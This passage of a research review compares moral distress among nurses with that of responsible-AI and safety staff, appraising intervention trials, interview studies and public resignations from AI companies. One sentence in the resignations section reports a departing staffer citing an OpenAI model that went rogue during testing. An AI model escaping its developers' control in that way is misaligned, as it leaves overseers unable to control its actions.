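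If training does lower scores, it may be because nurses learn to object effectively and prevent some bad situations, which they should then report less often. Or they may meet the same situations as often as before but be less distressed by them. Oelhafen and colleagues pointed out that multiplying frequency by distress makes these two changes indistinguishable. The second has a drawback for hospitals, because nurses who are less distressed may also object less.

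Training can also increase distress, at least for a while. *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, by Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), cites a pilot study at an American burn center in which nurses' distress rose immediately after an educational program. Perhaps the nurses had learned to recognize problems they used to put up with.

### Writing and group discussion

The other two randomized trials in the map found no reduction in moral distress, but one is much stronger evidence than the other that the remedy it tested doesn't work.

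In *The effectiveness of narrative writing on the moral distress of intensive care nurses*, Saeedi, Jouybari and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 120 Iranian nurses from adult and neonatal intensive care into two groups. For eight weeks, one group wrote about their deepest emotions and most stressful experiences at work, a kind of writing that seems to help some people after a trauma. Among the 106 nurses who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in how intense their distress was (p = 0.8) or how often they felt it (p = 0.5).

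With about 53 nurses in each group, this trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a little over half a standard deviation, roughly the size of the effect in Abbasi's workshop trial. The writing exercise probably did not have an effect that large, though it may have helped a little. Saeedi and colleagues suspect that some nurses held back because they feared how managers would react. If they are right, a version with stronger privacy guarantees might help more, but it still would not remove the constraints the nurses were writing about.

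Brännström and colleagues ran the only cluster-randomized trial in the map, randomizing whole wards rather than individual nurses. This suits group discussions, because colleagues on the same ward would otherwise tell each other about them. Nine wards at a Swedish university hospital took part, five with discussions and four without. Once a month for six months, three to twelve staff from different professions met for an hour with a trained colleague to discuss a case from their own ward. They described what had happened and how it made them feel, identified the ethical problem, looked at it from several perspectives, and considered what they could do.

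Average MMD-HP scores barely moved:

| | Before | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with discussions | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Wards without discussions | 65 | 60 | 66 |

Only 58 people completed all three surveys, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 70. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about 25 points either way for the difference between the groups at six months, and probably more, because staff on the same ward tend to give similar answers. The discussions could therefore have raised or lowered distress by 20 points without the trial detecting it. The COVID-19 pandemic made the result even harder to interpret, because some of the wards switched to different patients.

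The researchers did find a better ethical climate on the wards with discussions, where ratings rose from 41 to 44 out of 60, while ratings on the other wards fell from 39 to 37. This evidence is limited because the wards with discussions had higher ratings before the first session, and neither group's change was statistically significant.

Even if climate really improved, the trial could not have detected the expected drop in distress, so its result does not count against the idea that a better climate reduces distress. The two groups' climate scores diverged by about 5 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. If the correlations of −0.3 to −0.49 in the nurse surveys were entirely causal, a difference of that size would lower distress by about 7 to 11 points. The trial's margin of error was 25 points.

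*Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (Wocial, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested ethics conversations with a crossover design, in which groups go through the conditions at different times and can be compared. Lang-Illievich and colleagues list this study among the controlled studies that found no change.

### Mindfulness, rounds and debriefing

*Mindful Ethical Practice and Resilience Academy* (Rushton, Swoboda and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a longer program that combines mindfulness with practice in handling ethical problems, partly in simulated cases. Cynda Hylton Rushton, a nursing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, developed the program with colleagues. Nurses attend six four-hour workshops over 12 weeks, according to OR Manager (2023), a trade publication for operating room managers. Rushton and colleagues concluded that the program improved nurses' skills in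 dealing with ethical challenges.

The researchers later surveyed 245 nurses before the program, right after it, and three and six months later. OR Manager lists ethical confidence, moral competence, resilience, work engagement, mindfulness and lower burnout among the strongest effects. It does not list moral distress, though the researchers had measured it in the original study. The results are encouraging for nurses' well-being, but the researchers did not assign nurses to the program at random, and people who sign up for 24 hours of workshops may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect how they do afterward.

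Researchers reported a significant reduction in moral distress after another mindfulness program in the map, but they measured it with a single item, and their study was not randomized either.

In a 2017 paper, Lucia Wocial and another group of colleagues reported trying special rounds in a pediatric intensive care unit. Rounds are meetings at which staff review patients' treatment, and these brought several professions together and included ethics support. They address the source of the distress more directly than a mindfulness course does, because the people in the room can change a child's treatment. The paper's title refers to "decreasing moral distress", but Lang-Illievich and colleagues do not count its result as a clear reduction. All eight reductions they found came from education, ethics consultation or the mindfulness program. Wocial's team used two distress scales, so the nurses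 may have improved on only one. The team did not randomize anyone, so other changes on the unit could have affected the scores.

Debriefing, a guided conversation after a difficult case, is a popular remedy with little evidence behind it. Browning and Cruz tested a version based on social work with American intensive care nurses in 2018, and Fontenot and White ran a pilot project with critical care nurses in 2019. Both teams used a standard moral distress scale, but neither randomized the nurses, and neither result is among the eight clear reductions. Staff do seem to like debriefing. *Caring for Caregivers*, a 2026 review of research on burn teams, describes pilot projects in which participants were highly satisfied and felt less stressed. These findings are a good reason to offer debriefing to people who want it, but they don't show that it reduces moral distress.

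### Moral distress consultation services

A moral distress consultation is for the staff, unlike an ordinary ethics consultation, and is meant to identify what is stopping them from doing what they think is right. Amos and colleagues describe how these consultations work at two hospitals in the eastern United States, which started their services in 2006 and 2015.

1. A nurse, physician or other health worker pages the service, which takes requests at any hour.
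2. The service schedules a one-hour meeting, in person or online, at a time when people from as many of the professions involved as possible can come.
3. Two consultants run the meeting. One leads the discussion and the other takes notes.
4. They explain what moral distress is, and the group identifies what is causing it. The causes may lie with the patient's treatment, the team or the whole hospital.
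5. The group works out which barriers are keeping people from acting and suggests ways around them. These could be as simple as regular meetings between nurses and physicians, or could involve asking senior managers to change a policy.
6. The person who asked for the consultation gets a written summary. Nothing goes into the patient's record.
7. The consultants review the case at a regular meeting with the hospital's other ethics consultants, and offer further help if somebody asks for it.

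The service is not meant to replace the staff's own efforts. One consultant hoped that people who had been through the process once would use the same approach next time without calling. Others thought the service was valuable partly because a consultant can tell a senior manager that something is unacceptable when a nurse or ward manager might not dare to.

By June 2023, the two services had completed a combined 256 consultations, or about ten a year each, at hospitals with more than 650 beds. That is few given how common moral distress seems to be. Consultants said many staff had never heard of the service and high turnover made it hard to publicize it. One wished leaders would stop seeing people who ask for help as "whiners or complainers".

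Epstein, Shah and Marshall (2021), in *Effect of a Moral Distress Consultation Service on Moral Distress, Empowerment*, evaluated 21 consultations. They compared 30 surveys from staff beforehand with 116 from people who had attended. Moral distress fell by a small but statistically significant amount, especially in intensive care. Staff's sense of empowerment did not change, which is disappointing because the service is meant to help people act.

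In Relias Media's *Some Consults Specifically Address Moral Distress*, Epstein gave two reasons for the small effect. First, some people arrived with little distress, realized during the hour how bad the situation was, and left more upset, while others arrived very distressed and felt better once they learned that their colleagues shared their concerns. Second, the situation was still going on when the meeting ended, because the group had only just decided what to do about it.

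A later evaluation had a similar result. Kusterbeck reports that Amos and colleagues surveyed 52 people at 20 consultations, and average distress fell from 5.9 to 5.3 on a scale of 0 to 10. Before the consultations, participants mostly blamed problems within their team, such as poor communication. Afterward, they mostly blamed the system, including a lack of support from managers and having too many patients to care for safely. People who blame staffing levels instead of a colleague may well understand the problem more accurately but be no closer to solving it.

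Regression to the mean is probably less of a problem here than in studies with months between surveys, because staff's circumstances change little during a one-hour meeting. But the Moral Distress Thermometer normally measures distress over the past two weeks, so a lower score immediately after the meeting reflects a different view of the same events. It could also reflect gratitude to the consultants.

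*Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) includes a survey in which 28 of 35 respondents said that involving an ordinary ethics service had at least somewhat reduced their moral distress. They may have been right, but they could not know how distressed they would have been without the service, and people tend to answer more favorably when asked directly whether a service helped.

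How often the group's plans work would be the most useful thing to know, but according to Amos and colleagues, neither hospital tracks whether anyone carries them out. One consultant said that staff had seen the service change policies, so some consultations probably remove constraints. The services would learn more by recording what each group decided and checking a few months later what came of it than by doing another survey at the end of the meeting.

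### Letting nurses request palliative care

The one study in the map that mainly targeted the source of moral distress tested a change in nurses' authority. *Palliative Care Consultation Policy Change and Its Effect on Nurses' Moral Distress* (Bosshardt, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) studied an American academic medical center that began letting nurses request palliative care consultations on their own initiative. Palliative care specialists relieve the symptoms of serious illness and help patients and families decide what they want from treatment. A nurse who thinks a dying patient is getting the wrong care can then bring in someone with the expertise and standing to question the plan.

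The researchers emailed nurses the Moral Distress Scale–Revised before the change and again six months after it. They found statistically significant changes on four items:

| Share of nurses who often or very often reported | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for a hopelessly ill patient | 34.6% | 23.1% | 0.040 |
| Giving less than optimal care because of pressure from administrators or insurers | 14.4% | 21.1% | 0.038 |
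| Caring for patients they did not feel qualified to care for | 5.3% | 14.8% | 0.006 |
| Working with incompetent colleagues | 13.9% | 26.9% | 0.006 |

The first item, which the policy was most likely to affect, improved, but the other three got worse. Permission to call palliative care is unlikely to make nurses feel less qualified or see their colleagues as less competent, so something else had probably changed at the hospital. In their comments, the nurses mentioned inadequate staffing, poor communication and a lack of education. If staffing got worse during those six months, it could have hidden a benefit of the policy.

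These results could also be due to chance. The scale has 21 items, and if the tests were independent, there would be about a 66 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed. This is a serious problem for the first item, whose p-value is just below 0.05, but less so for the two items with p-values of 0.006. The study does not appear to have included a comparison hospital, which would have shown whether the same changes were happening elsewhere.

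So the only direct test of addressing the source of moral distress is inconclusive. The change it tested was also fairly modest, since nurses gained the power to bring in another adviser but not to stop a treatment. A better study would introduce the policy on some wards before others, count how often nurses used it, and check whether treatment changed when they did.

Piscitello, Lamadrid and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Triggered Palliative Medicine Consults on Nurse Moral Distress*, studied consultations that started automatically, without anyone requesting them, when patients in a medical intensive care unit met certain criteria. Nurses' moral distress did not change, although patients with do-not-resuscitate orders had shorter stays. This study is not in the gap map either. It suggests that treatment can change without nurses feeling much better, but automatic consultations also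 give nurses no more say than they had before. If powerlessness is a large part of moral distress, a consultation that a nurse can request might help more than an automatic one, but nobody has compared the two.

*An educational program of reducing moral distress (PRMD) in nurses* (Tavakol, Molazem and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that combined training with meetings at which ward managers tried to correct how they distributed work. Nurses' average distress changed significantly over the two months after the program, and the researchers credit both the teaching and the managers' involvement. This is the most encouraging result for addressing the causes of distress, but the study can't show how much the managers contributed because the nurses got both at once.

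### Untested remedies and ineffective ones

Few of these remedies have failed in a study good enough to show that they don't work. The evidence of failure is strongest for the writing exercise, but even that may have a small benefit. The trial of the Swedish discussion groups was too small to show whether they work. The research hardly covers extra staff or real authority for nurses over treatment, and the on-call limits that some ethics consultants recommend are untested. Lang-Illievich and colleagues likewise interpret the gaps in their map as places where nobody has published an evaluation.

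Education has been tested in the most trials, partly because it is cheap and easy to test. An employer looking for an "evidence-based" remedy may therefore mistake it for the safest choice. A hospital that chose only from remedies with published trials would rarely choose to remove a constraint. *Caring for Caregivers* cites several reviews that judged narrower measures to have little effect where staffing is unsafe. This seems plausible, although it is mainly expert opinion.

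Calling a program "organizational" can also be misleading. In their review of research on nurses in specialized hospitals, Alfaifi and colleagues classify only one of 25 studies as describing an organizational response that a hospital had both introduced and evaluated. The response was a reflective practice program for nurses who cared for dying patients. Lang-Illievich and colleagues classify the same program as a team-level remedy that helps people after the event. A hospital may pay for reflection sessions and count them as organizational change without changing how it operates.

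### Effects on staying in the job

None of the trials described here reports whether its remedy kept anyone from leaving. The trial of Rushton's mindfulness and ethics program comes closest because the researchers measured turnover intention, which fell significantly between the start and end of the program, according to OR Manager. But AACN's *The Mindful Ethical Practice and Resilience Academy*, a summary of the follow-up study, suggests that addressing burnout and turnover intention may require booster sessions or changes to the work environment. This implies that the improvements in those two measures did not last as well as the others.

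Abbasi and colleagues registered moral distress as their only outcome. Brännström and colleagues used the MMD-HP, which ends by asking whether people have left a position because of moral distress or are thinking of doing so, but their paper gives no results for those questions. Fifty-eight people would also have been far too few to detect a change in departures. A trial that randomized individual nurses would need about 1,800 of them to detect a fall in yearly departures from 20 to 15 percent with 80 percent power, and one that randomized wards would need more.

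Such a trial would be too big for a single ward, but a large hospital group could run one. It could give nurses at half of its hospitals the right to request palliative care for patients a year before the rest, then use payroll records to compare how many nurses left. Until someone does this, lower distress scores are at best indirect evidence that a remedy will keep people in their jobs.

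## Studies of responsible-AI staff inside technology companies

Most workplace research on people who raise concerns about AI covers responsible-AI staff, who work on fairness, transparency, privacy and related issues. Like safety staff, they look for problems in products that colleagues want to release, and they rarely make the final decision. But most of the research is about older kinds of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or recommend content, rather than the most advanced general-purpose models. It is also less precise than the research on nurses, because most of it relies on interviews.

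### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, with an average of 201 respondents, and only two ran controlled experiments. These methods are good for finding out what staff complain about, but much less useful for measuring how common each complaint is or determining what would fix it.

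More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often prioritize building and releasing products over responsible-AI work. The reviewers counted papers, and many papers drew on people from several companies, so this figure isn't the share of companies that do so. But the complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025 by many different research groups, so a few bad employers can't explain it.

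Because responsible-AI work is a low priority, staff often have to fit their tests into a product team's schedule and budget, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Executives also tend to push back if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups give even less support than large companies because many are struggling to survive.

The number of studies that Deng and colleagues cite for each effect on staff varies a lot:

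| Reported problem | Studies cited |
|---|---|
| Frustration over a lack of time, staff or support | 18 |
| Being unable to do the work to the standard they want | 11 |
| Colleagues choosing better-resourced work instead | 8 |
| Burnout driven by understaffing | 6 |
| Fragile roles with little job security | 3 |
| Fear that the work is becoming a box-ticking exercise | 3 |
| Severely understaffed responsible-AI teams | 1 |

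These are minimum figures, since the reviewers may not have cited every relevant study. Even so, some claims have less support than their wording suggests. The reviewers write that "many studies" describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, but cite only one, which is about tools for interpreting AI models. They cite several others for shortages of particular specialists, such as designers, policy experts and engineers.

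Interviewees' reports that colleagues chose other work are the closest this research comes to evidence of attrition. These reports are secondhand, and they seem to cover people who avoided responsible-AI work from the start as well as people who gave it up.

The 11 studies in which staff could not work to their own standard may be the best evidence of moral distress, although the term doesn't appear in the review. Staff who have to cut short a test they believe is needed to protect people meet even the narrow definition. Some of the frustration could also be wounded professional pride, which an interviewer would find hard to distinguish from moral distress.

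The review also records improvements. Before 2022, most responsible-AI work depended on individual employees who cared about it and improvised. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and oversight committees, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward performance ratings. In one of the reviewed studies, Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they felt that AI ethics had come to matter more.

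Deng and colleagues warn that formal roles and committees may change little if they have no influence on product decisions. A company could therefore appear to have improved while its staff remained as frustrated as before. In the research on nurses, a good ethical climate meant that raising a concern could affect a decision, and having a committee does not guarantee that.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. Microsoft develops AI and produced Fairlearn, one of the fairness tools whose growing use the reviewers count as progress. These ties are a reason for some caution about the improvements, but less of a reason to doubt the finding about low priority, which reflects badly on the industry that employs most of the reviewers.

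### Where the burnout claim comes from

Deng and colleagues write that studies widely cite understaffing as a major driver of burnout, because it makes staff take on work beyond their formal roles. They cite six studies but do not explain how any of them established this, and at least two of the six did not measure burnout.

One of the two, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 217 software practitioners about ethical problems in their employers' products and whether they could do anything about them. None of the questions concerned burnout, exhaustion or stress. The respondents were developers, testers, data scientists and others recruited through a paid survey website, not responsible-AI staff. The survey deliberately covered software in general, so it is a slightly odd fit for a review that excluded studies of ordinary software engineering.

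The other study, *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), involved 16 people in three company teams and one activist group. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game compared with discussions at work. They wanted to know what makes people feel free to criticize a project, and they did not measure burnout either. They mention earlier research on isolation and malaise among technology workers, but these are not the same as burnout.

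The other four studies are about cooperation between professions on fairness, methods for assessing fairness, how staff learn responsible AI on the job, and moral engagement among developers of healthcare AI. None was mainly about burnout. Their participants may well have described exhaustion, but the review gives no rate or score from any of the four studies.

Burnout among responsible-AI staff is still plausible. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) modeled burnout among software developers whose companies were adopting generative AI. Developers whose job demands were one standard deviation higher averaged about 0.40 standard deviations more burnout, and those with one standard deviation more autonomy and learning resources averaged 0.36 less. Workload mattered more than organizational pressure, and autonomy mattered more than learning resources. If responsible-AI staff have too much work and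 too little control over it, we would expect them to burn out more than their colleagues, though this is an inference from developers, who do a different job.

Red teamers, who try to provoke an AI model into harmful behavior so that the company can fix it, do work much closer to that of safety staff. In *AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle content for responsible AI, some red teamers worried about how they would cope as the volume of work grew, and one said everybody on the team was nervous about it. The study recommends clearer career paths, partly because people see these jobs as short-term. Workers who see no future in a job may leave without being burned out or morally distressed.

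### Stress, departures and "ethical fatigue"

The best-known early study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States, about what helped and hindered responsible-AI work. More than half did this work alone, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to be released. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers by doing this, and many had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

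Interviewees also complained that nobody knew whose job the work was, that companies acted mainly after bad publicity, and that their employers judged them on revenue or user numbers. One data scientist had noticed ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions, and it was difficult to get managers and the responsible-AI team to talk to each other.

A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress related to the work, although the study was not intended to examine well-being. The researchers also noticed some voices change when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability. Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, but the paper does not report how many or why. These departures are weak evidence that the work causes people to leave. If yearly turnover was around 15 percent, the figure from the research on nurses, we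 would expect three or four of the 26 interviewees to leave in that time anyway, and the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted many jobs.

The researchers also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how a company could better support this work. Several groups wanted employees and committees to have the power to stop an AI system without being overruled. This power would address the source of the distress, and it would be much stronger than the right one hospital gave its nurses to request palliative care consultations. However, the groups only suggested the idea, and the workshop did not test it.

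*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, describes "ethical fatigue". This is a supplementary finding, because the research questions were about where bias in AI comes from, what harm it does and how to reduce it. Participants often had to justify spending time on fairness to people who cared about deadlines, budgets and performance figures. Good intentions at the start of a project weakened as it went on.

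Ethical fatigue sounds much like the numbness that Epstein and Hamric describe as one possible result of repeated moral distress. It could also be ordinary tiredness from losing the same argument many times. Malone-Gawu did not score it on a scale, so it cannot be compared with moral distress or burnout in nurses.

The dissertation is reasonable evidence that some practitioners experience ethical fatigue, but its nine interviews provide almost no evidence of how common it is. Even if only one in five practitioners experienced it, a random group of nine would have about an 87 percent chance of including at least one who did.

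### Comparing the causes with those in nurses

Understaffing is a leading complaint among both nurses and responsible-AI staff. Mai and colleagues surveyed German nurses and found that it caused them more distress than any other situation. An understaffed ward still has to look after every patient, so nurses see who goes without care, whereas an understaffed responsible-AI team can run fewer tests and nobody may ever find out what it missed. This could make the shortage less distressing, or it could leave staff worrying about harms they never had time to look for.

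German nurses ranked administrative and budget pressure second, and responsible-AI staff complain similarly about product launches. The survey by Olson and colleagues gives this some support. Of the 22 respondents whose employers put deadlines first when designing new features, 14 said this interfered with attention to ethics. However, 57 percent of those who answered the question said their employer gave most weight to high quality standards, including safety. Deadlines may therefore be a serious problem in a minority of software companies, although people hired specifically to find problems might give a less favorable account.

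Lack of power over decisions is probably the closest match to the clinical research. In the same survey, 123 people reported ethical issues in their employer's software. About a quarter of those who said whether they could intervene answered "rarely" or "never", and 27 percent of those who said how often their views influenced the final product answered the same way. A third of the sample lived in Africa, and respondents from the Global South were more likely to feel that their employers valued their opinions, so the results for American and European companies alone would probably be worse.

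Nurses often have to carry out decisions they object to, whereas a responsible-AI employee who objects to a product may have no part in building it. Some software workers are closer to the nurse's position. In the survey, 68 of 181 respondents said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

Nurses in several studies described physicians and managers who disregarded their opinions. The company employees Widder and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience, but they also censored themselves. One woman had been told that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to save her disagreements for the issues she cared about most. Others avoided certain topics when a manager was present. These worries closely match the MMD-HP item on fear of retribution, one of the three items that would need no rewriting for an AI company.

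Colleagues could also dismiss a concern, valid or not, as "out of scope", meaning that the team could not act on it. Hospitals do not seem to have an exact equivalent, since a nurse's concern usually involves a patient the team is already treating. Members of one group that advised on the ethics of its company's products, however, played the game with their manager and said they could speak freely.

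Nurses complain about colleagues who lack competence, while in the research on AI companies, the staff responsible for the work often lack training themselves. More than 120 of the papers in the review by Deng and colleagues report too little expertise, even among people assigned to responsible-AI tasks. This may leave staff more uncertain than constrained. A woman without an engineering background told Widder and colleagues that when an engineer seems to be mistaken, she thinks, "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong." The nurse whom McCarthy and Monteverde quote had the same doubt, and training could help with it.

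Nurses and responsible-AI staff both dislike paperwork, but for different reasons. Paperwork was the second most frequent difficulty for intensive care nurses in Latvia. Responsible-AI staff are more worried that filling in a form will replace the work it is meant to record. Hiring an assistant to do the paperwork might solve the nurses' problem, but it could make the responsible-AI staff's problem worse.

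Futile treatment, a major cause of distress in many intensive care units, has no clear counterpart in these studies, where the possible harm is usually to strangers. If futile treatment is so distressing because clinicians have close contact with the person harmed, safety staff may be spared some of the worst distress.

Some responsible-AI staff have unclear or unpaid roles. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another interview study, found that AI ethics teams were so new and small that contractors and volunteers did a significant part of the work. This problem hardly appears in the surveys of nurses, who have well-defined jobs. It seems closer to the situation of clinical ethics consultants, about a quarter of whom did their consulting unpaid in the survey by Wasserman and colleagues. People in such roles could easily leave because of poor conditions, as some ethics consultants have, even if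 their employers always listened to them.

The causes of moral distress in nurses match the technology workers' accounts well when they come from the organization, and poorly when they come from caring for a patient. The comparison is limited because nurses rated a fixed list of situations, while most of the technology workers answered open questions about obstacles to their work. People asked about organizational obstacles will mostly describe those, and someone troubled by a harmful product may never mention it.

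### No scores and few frontier staff

Deng and colleagues report no scores from a validated scale of moral distress, moral injury or burnout, and no figures for how many responsible-AI staff leave each year. Neither do Rakova and colleagues, Widder and colleagues, Olson and colleagues, or Malone-Gawu. This research therefore cannot show whether responsible-AI staff are more distressed than nurses, or whether the most distressed are the most likely to quit.

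There is even less evidence about safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The review describes no survey of them, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. Staff there might have more money and influence than the average responsible-AI team. They might also be under more pressure, because their companies release models quickly and the harms they worry about are larger. These studies don't show which is closer to the truth.

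The people who agree to an interview may be unusual too. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through others, who probably recommended people with similar views. Many teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. The teams that accepted may have been more comfortable with criticism than most, in which case the study would understate the problem. Confidentiality agreements could have the same effect, since employees with serious complaints may be the least free to describe them. But people with a grievance may also be more willing to talk, and these opposing biases may not cancel out.

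Many studies also miss the people who left. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, interviewed 14 people who had been in their current responsible-AI jobs for at least three months. That was sensible for a study of what the job involves, but it excluded anyone who had quit in frustration. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) included former as well as current ethics workers among its 25 interviewees, but that sample is still far too small to estimate how many people leave or why.

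Vaast's second round of interviews shows that researchers can find the same AI practitioners again after three years. Rakova and colleagues had already asked their interviewees about accountability, incentives and ethical tensions, and knew that some of them had left their organizations within a year. A short second interview with those who left and those who stayed could have shown whether the two groups had described their work differently.

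## Public resignations from AI companies over safety

Interview studies mostly reach people who are still in their jobs. Public resignation statements fill part of that gap, because the people who write them have left and usually explain why. Like a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail, a resignation statement can show that something happens and suggest a cause, but it cannot show how common it is.

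The eight cases here date from May 2024 to October 2026 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five of the people worked on safety or on policy for advanced AI. The other three worked in other research or engineering jobs, so safety staff were not the only objectors.

### Too little computing power and an unanswered proposal

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He also co-led its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI more capable than humans. When OpenAI created the team, it publicly pledged to give it 20 percent of the company's computing resources, according to Lawfare. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite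 some time, until we reached a breaking point".

Leike said the company had given his team a job without the means to do it, which is close to the nurses' complaint about understaffing. Leike didn't say in his posts how much computing power the team received, so they don't show how far OpenAI fell short of its pledge.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes his resignation in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. By his account, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies in early 2026 to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Google signed a contract with the Pentagon,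 and Turner found out from a Signal group. In a longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he adds that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign and had largely ignored his warnings.

After that, Turner writes, "I just couldn't do any more work." He left on June 9 and did not join another AI company. The British nurses who felt that nobody treated them as credible had a similar complaint. Nobody explained to Turner why Google rejected his terms, though he might have quit even if someone had.

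Turner says the contract puts no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of BBC interviews, reports that the contract allows any lawful government purpose but includes wording that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the wording is binding.

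### Limits on publishing

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He left in October 2024 and gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but the limits had "become too much" for him.

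He also wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, when he commented on AI policy. OpenAI could not have given him that independence while he worked there, even if it had relaxed its publication rules. He felt he had done much of what he came to do, and he had already told the executives and the board what he thought was missing. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, especially on safety and security.

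Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. He and Brundage may be describing the same review process. Brundage saw it as a normal constraint of working in industry that had become too strict, while Kokotajlo saw it as a way of pushing safety research aside.

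### Principles that did not guide decisions

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In his letter to colleagues, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he kept noticing how hard it was for people to act on their values. He saw this in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic, where he said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter doesn't mention a specific decision he opposed or anyone who overruled him. He had covered the subject in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

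Much of the letter is warm. Sharma praises his colleagues' kindness, says he achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and is proud of helping to build defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He was also thinking of studying poetry. A reader could conclude that he was distressed by the company's compromises, that he had finished one stage of his life, or both.

In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay about the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She feared the company would abandon its own principles to keep people using the product. She objected to a specific business decision, so her objection is easier to assess than Sharma's, although much of the harm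 she feared had yet to happen.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that a single human error can't cause a disaster. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Many responsible-AI staff have also complained about launch schedules, but Robinson could cite a safety failure that had already happened.

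### Rejecting the whole enterprise

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

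Coxon objected to the AI race itself, which one company could leave but not end. More computing power for safety research or a faster reply from a manager would not have answered that objection. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning but stayed in their jobs, so people can share this view of the danger and still disagree about whether to quit.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026. She had first worked on AI for routing electricity through the grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she came to question her role after learning about Google's contract with the Israeli military. When news of the Pentagon contract came out in April, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday to cover the time. She told the BBC that she was ashamed to work for Google.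 In her letter to colleagues, she went beyond the military contracts and said that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good.

Other people outside safety teams resigned over military work in 2026. René Mayrhofer, a security director at Google, complained that nobody inside the company was debating or explaining its Pentagon contract, according to Business Today (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its own Pentagon contract but expressed "deep respect" for its chief executive and team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. A company that looked for moral distress only among its safety staff would miss these people.

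### How many of the cases are moral distress?

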